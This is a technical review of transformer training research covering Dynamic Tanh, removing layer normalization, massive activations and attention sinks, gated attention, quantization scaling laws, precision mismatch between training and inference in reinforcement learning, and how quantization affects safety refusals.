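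This suggested replacing the layer with a fixed curve of the same shape, which Zhu and colleagues call *Dynamic Tanh* (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The network learns α, a single number for the whole layer, so DyT needs no averages over tokens or features.

They pretrained versions of Llama on 200 billion tokens with RMS normalization and with DyT:

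| Weights | Loss with RMS normalization | Loss with DyT | Average test score, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.513 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.529 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.536 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.549 |

The match required tuning the starting value of α at each model size, and wider models needed smaller values. The researchers also added a learned scaling factor after the first layer. DyT did not replace batch normalization well in standard residual image networks, so the result does not extend to every kind of normalization.

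In an ablation that removed the squashing function, tanh, but kept α, a vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy on ImageNet and then diverged, compared with 82.5% for the full DyT. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a squashing function is essential for stable training. That is true of DyT, but their comparison includes a method without one, which instead limits the size of the weight matrices. It reached 82.5%, slightly above layer normalization's 82.3%. Transformers seem to need something that keeps activations under control, which can be either a squashing function or a limit on the weights.

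Later work has looked for better curves than tanh. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives one that treats extreme values more like layer normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses the error function, another S-shaped curve, and reports better results than layer normalization on images, speech and DNA. It attributes the gain mostly to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. If so, replacing the layer can change which solution training finds, even when it barely changes the training loss.

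### Removing the layers after training

Baroni and colleagues asked whether a trained model still needs layer normalization. In four GPT-2 models trained with it, they replaced the standard deviation σ in each normalization layer with a constant, its average over many tokens. This change makes the normalization layers linear.

Replacing every σ at once broke the models. The researchers therefore changed one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model briefly after each change. They also penalized differences in σ across tokens before the final layer, because a constant is a better substitute when σ varies less. As a control, they fine-tuned copies with normalization intact for the same number of steps. The table gives the loss on held-out web text.

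| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Fine-tuned without it | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

All four models without normalization had a lower loss than the originals, but fine-tuning the originals with normalization kept lowered the loss more. Without this control, the comparison could have hidden the increase in loss from removing normalization. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

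These models learned with normalization and could then do almost as well without it. A theorist may therefore be able to treat normalization as linear when describing a finished GPT-2, provided the model has had a chance to adapt, but cannot assume this when explaining how the model was able to train. The largest model has 1.5 billion weights and is several years old, and the removal procedure was unstable enough to need careful tuning, so newer models may behave differently.

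GPT-2 XL without normalization also failed severely on a few unfamiliar inputs. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, its average loss was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original model, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The difference in average loss came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. When the researchers filtered out text with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, such as unusual control characters, removing normalization increased the loss by only 0.025.

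Milder overconfidence affected all the models without normalization. One cause seems to be the loss of *confidence neurons*, which add nearly the same amount to the score of every possible next token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons act indirectly, by making the running total larger. This increases σ, so the final normalization shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less certain. With σ constant, the neurons can't have this effect. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average value, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the model without normalization did not change.

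### What removal showed about interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts. Layer normalization makes this harder because every part affects σ, the standard deviation the layer divides by, and σ affects everything that follows. A common shortcut is to hold σ at its measured value and treat the layer as linear.

The four-number example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one part of the network contributed 8 of the 10 in the last position. Without it, the inputs would be 2, 4, 4 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the last output would be −1 instead of 1.67. The true effect is 2.67, but holding σ at 3 gives an estimate of 2. For the first position, the same method gives −0.67, although the true effect is zero.

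*Direct logit attribution* uses this shortcut to estimate how much each part of the model contributes directly to its prediction. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the method's average error for attention heads was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval, 30% to 66%). After ordinary fine-tuning, the error was 58%. It was zero in the model without normalization, as it must be when the final layer is linear.

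Removing layer normalization did not make *attribution patching* more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an internal activation from one prompt into another, without rerunning the model for each copy. Interpretability researchers had suspected that layer normalization caused much of the method's error. On 480 prompts, Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of actually copying the activations, and the errors were about the same with and without normalization. Other nonlinear parts of the transformer are probably responsible.

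Models without normalization are therefore useful for checking some interpretability methods, but less reliable as stand-ins for the originals. Fixing σ makes attribution exact partly by disabling a mechanism that the original model uses. Confidence neurons do nothing in the simplified GPT-2 Medium, so a researcher who studied only that model would draw the wrong conclusion about their role in the original.

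## Massive activations and attention sinks

In the usual Pre-LN transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Normalization keeps the input to each layer in a moderate range, but nothing limits the total itself. In many language models, a few numbers in that total grow to thousands of times the typical size. The same models have attention heads that put most of their weight on the first token, even when that token carries little meaning. Researchers discovered these phenomena, called *massive activations* and *attention sinks*, by inspecting trained models. The standard theories of training had not predicted them.

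### Removing four activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. The largest activation it reports in LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, and the median is 0.2. The largest in Mixtral-8x7B is 7,100, and some in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000.

For a short text, one layer of LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The massive activations always occur in the same two features, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2, and their values stay almost constant until layer 30.

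The researchers changed only these activations, at the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
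| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero harmed the two models, but setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not. This contradicts wide-network theories in which no single neuron matters. The exact values of the massive activations hardly matter, though, because constants work just as well. A theorist describing these two models therefore can't leave out the massive activations, but can probably replace them with constants when predicting average performance.

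### Why attention needs a sink

For each token, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key from that token and each earlier one. The comparison with token j gives a score s_j, and the softmax turns the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head's output is Σ a_j v_j, where v_j is a third list of numbers, called the value, computed from token j.

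Softmax attention weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head can't ignore every token. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't change the weights, because the shift cancels out in the softmax. A head can instead put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose an attention head should contribute only when it finds a matching token. It sees three tokens with scalar values 2, 4 and 6, plus a sink with a score of 5 and a value of 0.

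| Scores of the three tokens | Sink | Weight on the sink | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | – | 4.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 98.0% | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 10 | Yes | 0.7% | 5.96 |

With a sink, the head adds almost nothing until a match appears, instead of an irrelevant average of 4. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a real head of this kind in Gemma 7B. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text, which has the smallest value.

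Massive activations help create the attention sink. Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, one equal to 2,000 and the rest about 0.2. Their root mean square is 31.25, so RMS normalization scales the large one to 64 and the others to about 0.0064. This removes almost all the information that distinguishes the token from others, so its key is nearly constant and attention heads can learn to find it in any text.

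*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps, usually feed-forward ones, add the large values, and late steps cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way whatever text follows. In all seven models examined, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single input channel to the feed-forward step controls whether massive activations appear.

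### Testing the sum-to-one explanation

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models with about 60 million weights, excluding token embeddings, and varied one part of the setup at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between updates 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-update run, but did not appear in models trained on very little data.

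They then changed how attention works. In one version, they added a learned key that belonged to no token and whose value vector was zero. In another, they replaced the exponential function with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and trained models with and without dividing the results by their sum.

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Held-out loss |
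|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

With the extra key, 73% of heads used it as their sink instead. The two sigmoid models are a better test because they differ only in whether the attention weights must sum to one. To count sinks in the model without this rule, the researchers rescaled its attention weights afterwards. Removing the rule nearly eliminated sinks in a 1-billion-parameter model too, where their share fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

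Massive activations also disappeared in the models with an extra key or unnormalized sigmoid attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they added a learned key and value to each attention head of a small GPT-2 model. The modified model performed as well as the standard version.

### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Because attention weights must sum to one, a head needs a sink to switch itself off. Barbero and colleagues argue that switching off is often useful because heads that attend to a sink blend less information between tokens, which prevents over-mixing. Repeated blending over many layers can otherwise make the tokens' representations too similar.

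To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and measured how far the effect spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start. But the wider spread could be a symptom of general damage, because removing the marker can break a model. In one of their own small models, which had always seen a marker during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

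Their account also predicts stronger sinks with longer texts and larger models. Models with 120 million weights had almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but many when trained on longer ones, although their losses were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the model with 8 billion weights, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. This fits the prediction, although the models differ in more than size.

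A result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues is harder to reconcile with over-mixing. They trained models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. When they counted the loss only from position 1,024 of each sequence onwards, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby tokens, and that this matters most when training includes predictions from short contexts.

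Barbero and colleagues lengthened the longest context, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the short contexts. Lengthening the longest context from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of sinks in the larger models, so the effect Barbero and colleagues saw may level off early. Over-mixing could still be one reason for sinks, but Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim, that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, looks doubtful.

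### Rotary position encoding

*Rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which AISI asks about in connection with massive activations, groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair in a query at position m and the matching pair in a key at position n then contribute

|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per token. The score thus depends on the distance between the tokens. If two pairs start out aligned and θ is 0.01 radians, their contribution falls to 54% of its maximum at a distance of 100 tokens. If θ is 0.0001, it hardly changes.

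In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that large entries are concentrated in particular regions of the query and key vectors, but not in the value vectors. They report that this concentration matters more for using information in the prompt than for recalling facts stored in the weights, and they attribute it to RoPE.

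These are different from massive activations, which occur in the running total from which the model computes queries and keys. Massive activations don't require RoPE, since GPT-2 has them and encodes position differently. Sinks don't require it either. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 20.4% of heads had a sink with no position encoding, compared with 18.2% with RoPE.

### Replacing the sink with a gate

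*Gated attention* gives a head a direct way to switch off. It multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

output × sigmoid(w · x)

Here x is the token's normalized representation and w is a list of learned weights. The gate can also have a separate number for each output element.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the element-by-element version in a model with 15 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, the largest activation (averaged over layers) fell from 1,053 to 94, and perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding at least as many weights elsewhere in the ungated model improved perplexity to 5.953 at best.

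Training was also more stable with gates. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model without gates diverged in a run of 1 trillion tokens, while the gated version trained successfully and performed slightly better than it did at a lower rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors.

Removing sinks doesn't explain all of the improvement in perplexity. When the researchers restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could not switch a head off, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention weight, but perplexity improved to 5.900, nearly half of the full gain. They attribute this improvement to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between two matrix multiplications.

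The largest difference appeared on texts longer than those in training. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on sequences of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, and the ungated model scored 79.5. After the researchers adjusted RoPE to extend the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated model scored 31.7. They suspect that the adjustment disrupts the attention scores on which sinks depend, but say they have no rigorous explanation. The gated model also had a slightly lower loss, so the two models were not exactly matched, but the difference in loss seems far too small to explain the gap.

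### Separating large activations from sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues used the same 7-billion-weight setup to test whether massive activations and sinks always occur together. They also retested gated attention, using both gates that respond to the current token and learned gates that are the same for every token.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
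| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each step | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, responding to the token | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, fixed | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

Changing the normalization shrank the largest activations, but the sinks remained. Removing short contexts left few sinks but made activations ten times larger. Neither phenomenon therefore requires the other. The researchers did not retune the other settings for each change, so the small differences in perplexity may not mean much, but the differences in activations and sinks are too large for the lack of retuning to matter.

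An activation of 520 still exceeds the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues use, so whether the extra normalization removed massive activations or only shrank them depends on the definition. Also normalizing queries and keys separately reduced the maximum to 92 and kept sinks in 42.0% of heads. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, similarly notes that the relationship between massive activations and attention sinks depends on how researchers identify massive activations.

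### By-product or necessary function?

Massive activations seem to be a by-product of the usual design, in which layers add their outputs to an unnormalized total that softmax attention then uses. Changing either part can remove them with little or no loss of performance. Attention sinks are closer to being necessary, because they are the only simple way for a head to contribute nothing under ordinary softmax attention. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that they are necessary for tasks in which the right response depends on a trigger. The proof would not apply to attention whose weights need not sum to one.

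The more general function is switching heads off when their contribution would not help. An extra key, a gate or unnormalized attention can each do this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment supports this interpretation, since gates that responded to the current token nearly eliminated the sinks, while fixed gates left them almost intact. Networks may not all need this function to the same degree. The models trained without short contexts reached the same perplexity with far fewer sinks and no gates, although their heads may have switched off in some other way.

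Large values may also help control the scale of a model's activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) examines GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with learned sinks built into its attention. The model has no massive activations and no sinks on real tokens, but a few features remain unusually large whatever the input. *A Unified View* argues that these features control scale through normalization, much as GPT-2's confidence neurons do. If this is right, a theoretical model of a transformer needs ways to switch heads off and adjust the scale of its activations, but it need not reproduce the particular large values that today's models use to do these things.

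## Low-precision arithmetic and quantization

Massive activations also make a model harder to *quantize*. Engineers quantize models to save memory and time, by rounding their numbers to a small set of levels. One very large value can make the rounding too coarse for all the other numbers that share its scale. Leaving rounding out of a theory usually causes only a small, regular error in forecasts of the loss, but in reinforcement learning, rounding can determine whether training works.

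### Rounding to a few bits

The simplest scheme uses evenly spaced levels. With 8 bits, the levels run from −127 to 127 times a step s. To choose s, an engineer divides the largest absolute value in a group of numbers by 127. Each number x then becomes

s × round(x/s)

If the largest value is 1,000, the step is about 7.9. A value of 5 becomes 7.9, and everything smaller than about 3.9, including the values near 1, becomes zero. Without the outlier, the largest value might be 2. The step would be 0.016, and 0.9 would become 0.898. This is why engineers usually give each small group of weights, often 128 of them, its own step.

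Rounding activations does more harm than rounding weights. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that training often diverged with 3-bit activations but still worked with 3-bit weights. Part of the difference arose because they used one rounding step size for a whole tensor of activations but many for the weights. Activations remained more sensitive when both had the same number of step sizes.

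### Quantizing after training or during it

*Post-training quantization* rounds the weights of a finished model. Methods such as GPTQ improve on simple rounding by choosing the rounded weights so that each layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

*Quantization-aware training* rounds the weights during training, so the loss measures the errors of the rounded network. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no information about how to change a weight. The *straight-through estimator* instead uses a slope of one within the range of rounding levels and zero outside it. Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, called the latent weight. Each update computes the loss and gradient with the rounded weights, then changes the latent weights.

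The latent copy matters because most updates are much smaller than the distance between levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and each update is 0.001. A latent weight that starts on one level rounds to the next level after about 50 updates in the same direction. If the computer stored only the rounded weight, rounding would erase each update.

AISI asks how this kind of training preserves accuracy when the weights are so coarse. One reason is that the gradient includes the effect of rounding, so training can adjust some weights to compensate for errors in others. Each neuron also adds up many weighted inputs, so the errors in its weights partly cancel. In *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022), the image classifier MobileNetV2 reached 71.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 8-bit weights and 69.5% with 3-bit weights, which can take only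 eight values. The 3-bit result required a correction because the weights did not settle.

### Weights that never settle

Nagel and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single weight. Suppose the available levels are 0 and 1, the best value is 0.8, and the loss is ½(q − 0.8)², where q is the rounded weight. The straight-through gradient is q − 0.8, which is −0.8 when the latent weight is below 0.5 and rounds to 0, and 0.2 when it is above 0.5 and rounds to 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the latent weight rises by 0.008 per step below 0.5 and falls by 0.002 per step above it, so it oscillates around 0.5.

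The rounded weight q therefore spends about four steps at 1 for every step at 0. Its average is 0.8, the right value, but stopping training at a random step leaves a one-in-five chance of getting 0, the worse of the two levels. Lowering the learning rate can stop the bouncing at the edge of stability, but here it only reduces the movement of the latent weight, and q still jumps between 0 and 1 just as often.

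In MobileNetV2, oscillating weights changed the layers' outputs so abruptly that the fixed averages batch normalization uses after training were wrong. Recomputing those averages raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5% with 3-bit weights and from 69.0% to 71.0% with 4-bit weights. ResNet18 gained less than 0.1 percentage points, because each output in its layers combines more weights, so the jumps average out.

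The oscillations also harmed the weights. Nagel and colleagues searched for the better of the two levels for each oscillating weight in the trained 3-bit model. This lowered the training loss from 1.357 to 1.307 and raised accuracy to 70.1%. Freezing weights during training once they began to oscillate raised accuracy to 70.3%. Most language models don't use batch normalization, so they should avoid the larger of the two problems, but the argument about a single weight applies to any network trained with the straight-through estimator.

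### Trading bits for weights

Kumar and colleagues looked for a general rule by training 465 language models at various precisions. They found that low precision during training acts like a reduction in the number of weights, from N to an effective number

N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

where P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. The three factors are for weights, activations and the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. The loss is then

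L = A N_eff^(−α) + B D^(−β) + E

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The fitted γ_w is about 2.7. Leaving aside an offset in the full fit, a model with 1 billion weights stored in 4 bits would perform like one with 0.77 billion weights at full precision, and one with 8-bit weights like one with 0.95 billion.

If the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P, the formula also gives the cheapest precision. To reach a given N_eff with all three parts at P bits and the same γ, an engineer pays in proportion to

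P / (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

This expression does not contain the compute budget, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs. Kumar and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 8 bits. Training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. Their experiments with models of up to 1.6 billion weights followed the predicted trend. On real hardware, however, halving the bits usually saves less than half the compute.

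A separate formula describes the increase in loss when an engineer quantizes the weights after training:

δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

Removing one bit multiplies the damage from quantization by about 5.4, doubling the training data multiplies it by 1.4, and doubling the number of weights reduces it by about a fifth. Once a small model has trained on enough data, an extra token does more damage than good, so further training makes the quantized model worse. At 8 bits this would take an unrealistic amount of data, but below 5 bits it matters for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight. Training at low precision reduces the damage because the weights have already adapted to rounding.

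These formulas suggest that a theorist can forecast the loss under exact arithmetic and then correct for rounding. But Kumar and colleagues measured only the loss, on models of one architecture trained on at most 26 billion tokens. They also warn that the constants depend on the setup.

### How the schedule changes the cost of rounding

The role of training data in the second formula is in doubt. Kumar and colleagues' exponent implies that ten times as much data should more than triple the quantization error. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open-source projects, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. One of the models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion weights and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its error rose early in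 this phase, stayed nearly level for the rest of it, and then jumped when the learning rate decayed.

To test the schedule's effect directly, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, using a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. The quantization error after decay was similar for every amount of data. When they used Kumar and colleagues' schedule, in which the rate falls gradually along a cosine curve, the error again increased with data. In a model with 70 million weights, the error increased with data even under the constant-then-decay schedule, but more slowly than under the cosine schedule. Kumar and colleagues had found the same dependence on data with another schedule, but its rate also fell throughout the run. Data may still have some effect, but much of the original trend seems to have come from the schedule.

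Curvature offers a plausible explanation. Rounding with step s moves each weight by an error of up to s/2 in either direction, with a variance of about s²/12. If the errors are independent, the average increase in loss near a minimum is about

(s²/24) × tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or the total curvature. Removing one bit doubles s and so quadruples the damage, which is not far from the fitted factor of 5.4. With the number of bits fixed, the damage depends on the total curvature. In the 160-million-weight model, this stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as it decayed, as the quantization error did. The sharpness also rose, consistent with the earlier finding that lowering the rate allows it to rise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they did not vary curvature on its own.

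The experiments also suggest ways to reduce the damage. Of two models with similar loss, the one trained at a peak learning rate of 0.003 degraded less under quantization than the one trained at 0.001. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a higher loss than learning-rate decay at full precision, but a lower loss after 3-bit quantization. Decay and averaging leave the weights in regions of different curvature, so models with the same loss at full precision could have different losses after quantization.

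### When the model that answers is not the model being updated

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. The model writes answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. In theory, the gradient is

average of R(y) ∇log π(y), over answers y drawn from π

where R(y) is the reward and π(y) is the probability that the model being updated gives to the answer. The formula assumes that the same π also generates the answers.

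In practice, a fast inference program generates the answers and separate training software recomputes their probabilities. Both use the same weights, but they may round at different points or add numbers in a different order. Their results can therefore differ even when both use BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models. In BF16, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

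Let μ(y) be the probability under the program that generates the answers. If a certain answer has μ = 2% and π = 1%, it appears twice as often as the formula assumes, and its reward counts for twice as much as it should. Multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), here ½, removes this bias. For an answer of T tokens, the ratio is a product:

π(y)/μ(y) = π(y₁)/μ(y₁) × π(y₂)/μ(y₂) × ⋯ × π(y_T)/μ(y_T)

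where each factor uses the probability of a token given the previous ones. Small errors can compound over a long answer. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured an average difference of 0.00065 per token between log μ and log π for a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that average, the log ratio for an 8,000-token answer would be about −5.2, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.005. The ratio also varies greatly between answers, so a few of them can dominate a corrected update.

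To limit this variation, engineers cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio is too high, but both methods bring back some bias. They can also correct each token separately, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not correct the probability of the text before the token.

Even with a perfect correction, training improves π, but users receive answers from μ, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the *deployment gap* in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*.

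### More precision or better agreement?

Qi and colleagues attributed the mismatch to BF16. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range of numbers and 7 for precision, while FP16, an older 16-bit format, uses 5 and 10. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

They then trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. They compared several versions of GRPO, a common training method that judges each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, and used two software frameworks.

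| Format and method | Highest training accuracy | Did training collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% in the two frameworks | Yes |
| BF16, capped correction for each token | 82% and 88% | Yes |
| BF16, correction for the whole answer | 95% | No, but it learned slowly |
| FP16 | 99% | No |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored about the same on two competition tests in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit arithmetic, so FP16 did not help by making the model better at mathematics. The differences between training methods also almost disappeared in FP16, which suggests that some methods had looked better mainly because they handled the mismatch better.

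Qi and colleagues conclude that low precision is the root cause of the instability. Later experiments suggest that agreement between the training and inference programs matters more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference program that matches the training program bit for bit. The paper compares two runs of a model with 30 billion weights, which differed only in whether the two programs matched. With a standard inference program, the model improved until step 280, and then its reward on new problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

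The same work shows how the damage can happen. In the first ten steps of training a smaller model with mismatched programs, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction when recomputed after the update, falling for tokens in good answers or rising for tokens in bad ones. With VeXact, none moved in the wrong direction. The problem was hard to detect from averages, because the mean difference between the programs was small while the log probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1. In one setup, measures of average change stayed close to normal while the reward was already falling.

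Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and varied whether each program ran in *compiled* mode, which merges several operations and rounds only at the end, or *eager* mode, which rounds after each operation. Training was stable when both programs used the same mode and collapsed when they used different modes. The eager pair rounded most often and was still stable, so low precision alone cannot explain the collapse.

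They also changed the rounding only in the part of the training software that computes rotary position encoding, to match the inference program. This prevented collapse in all four models they tried. In the three they measured, however, it reduced the average mismatch by only 3.4% to 22.1%. The programs therefore do not have to match exactly, and the average size of the mismatch seems to matter less than where it arises.

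The assumption of exact arithmetic therefore matters in reinforcement learning. A theory that assumes π = μ predicts that small enough updates raise the reward on average, but in these experiments the reward collapsed. Adding random noise of the same average size to the theory would probably not correct this prediction, because the harmful errors were systematic. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems and Qwen models with up to 30 billion weights. Developers can reduce the mismatch with the methods above, but it could become more important as they generate answers with even fewer bits to save time. *QaRL* (2026) addresses this by applying quantization-aware training to reinforcement learning, so that the training software imitates the low-bit rounding of the inference program.

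### Do quantized models keep refusing?

*Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and reports that quantization usually weakens both safety and instruction-following. However, using fewer bits sometimes made a model refuse more rather than less, and moderate 4-bit quantization in some cases preserved or improved trustworthiness. Because the effect is irregular, a developer can't safely estimate a model's refusal rate at 4 bits from the rates at 16 and 8 bits.

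A model's refusal rate can also stay the same while its responses to individual prompts change. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. After quantization, it complies with 20 that it used to refuse and refuses 20 that it used to answer. The rate is still 95%, but 20 of the failures are new. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) therefore tracks each of 1,894 prompts, 450 of which test for unnecessary refusals of safe requests. It quantizes only the key-value cache, which an operator can do without changing the weights, so two systems with identical weights may need separate tests.

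Some answers would change after any small disturbance to the model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that generic noise in the weights or activations may be enough to weaken safety behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantization with matched perturbations to test whether it has a more specific effect. If equal amounts of noise cause as many failures as quantization does, the remedy is to make refusals more robust in general, and a different quantization method may not help much.

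A safety test on a 16-bit model is therefore only indirect evidence about a 4-bit version. The developer should test the version that users will receive, with the same inference software and cache settings, and compare its answers with the original model's on each prompt. Running the original twice would show how many answers change without quantization. Even if none of 1,000 representative harmful prompts changes from refusal to compliance, the true rate of such changes could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 new failures in a million such requests.

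## Random seeds and the assumption that training finds one kind of solution

Training a model twice with the same code and data but different random seeds produces two different models, because the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Theories usually leave out this variation. This has little effect on predictions of average accuracy on familiar inputs, but it can make predictions of how a particular model will behave on unfamiliar inputs badly wrong.

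### Training without a route

To picture the Bayesian idealisation, imagine drawing random weights again and again, discarding every network that gets a training example wrong, and keeping the rest. The remaining networks are samples from the *posterior*. This procedure has no steps, learning rate or data order. In a more general version that tolerates errors, the posterior probability of the weights θ is proportional to

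φ(θ) exp(−nL(θ))

where φ(θ) is the probability of drawing θ at the start, n is the number of examples and L is the average loss.

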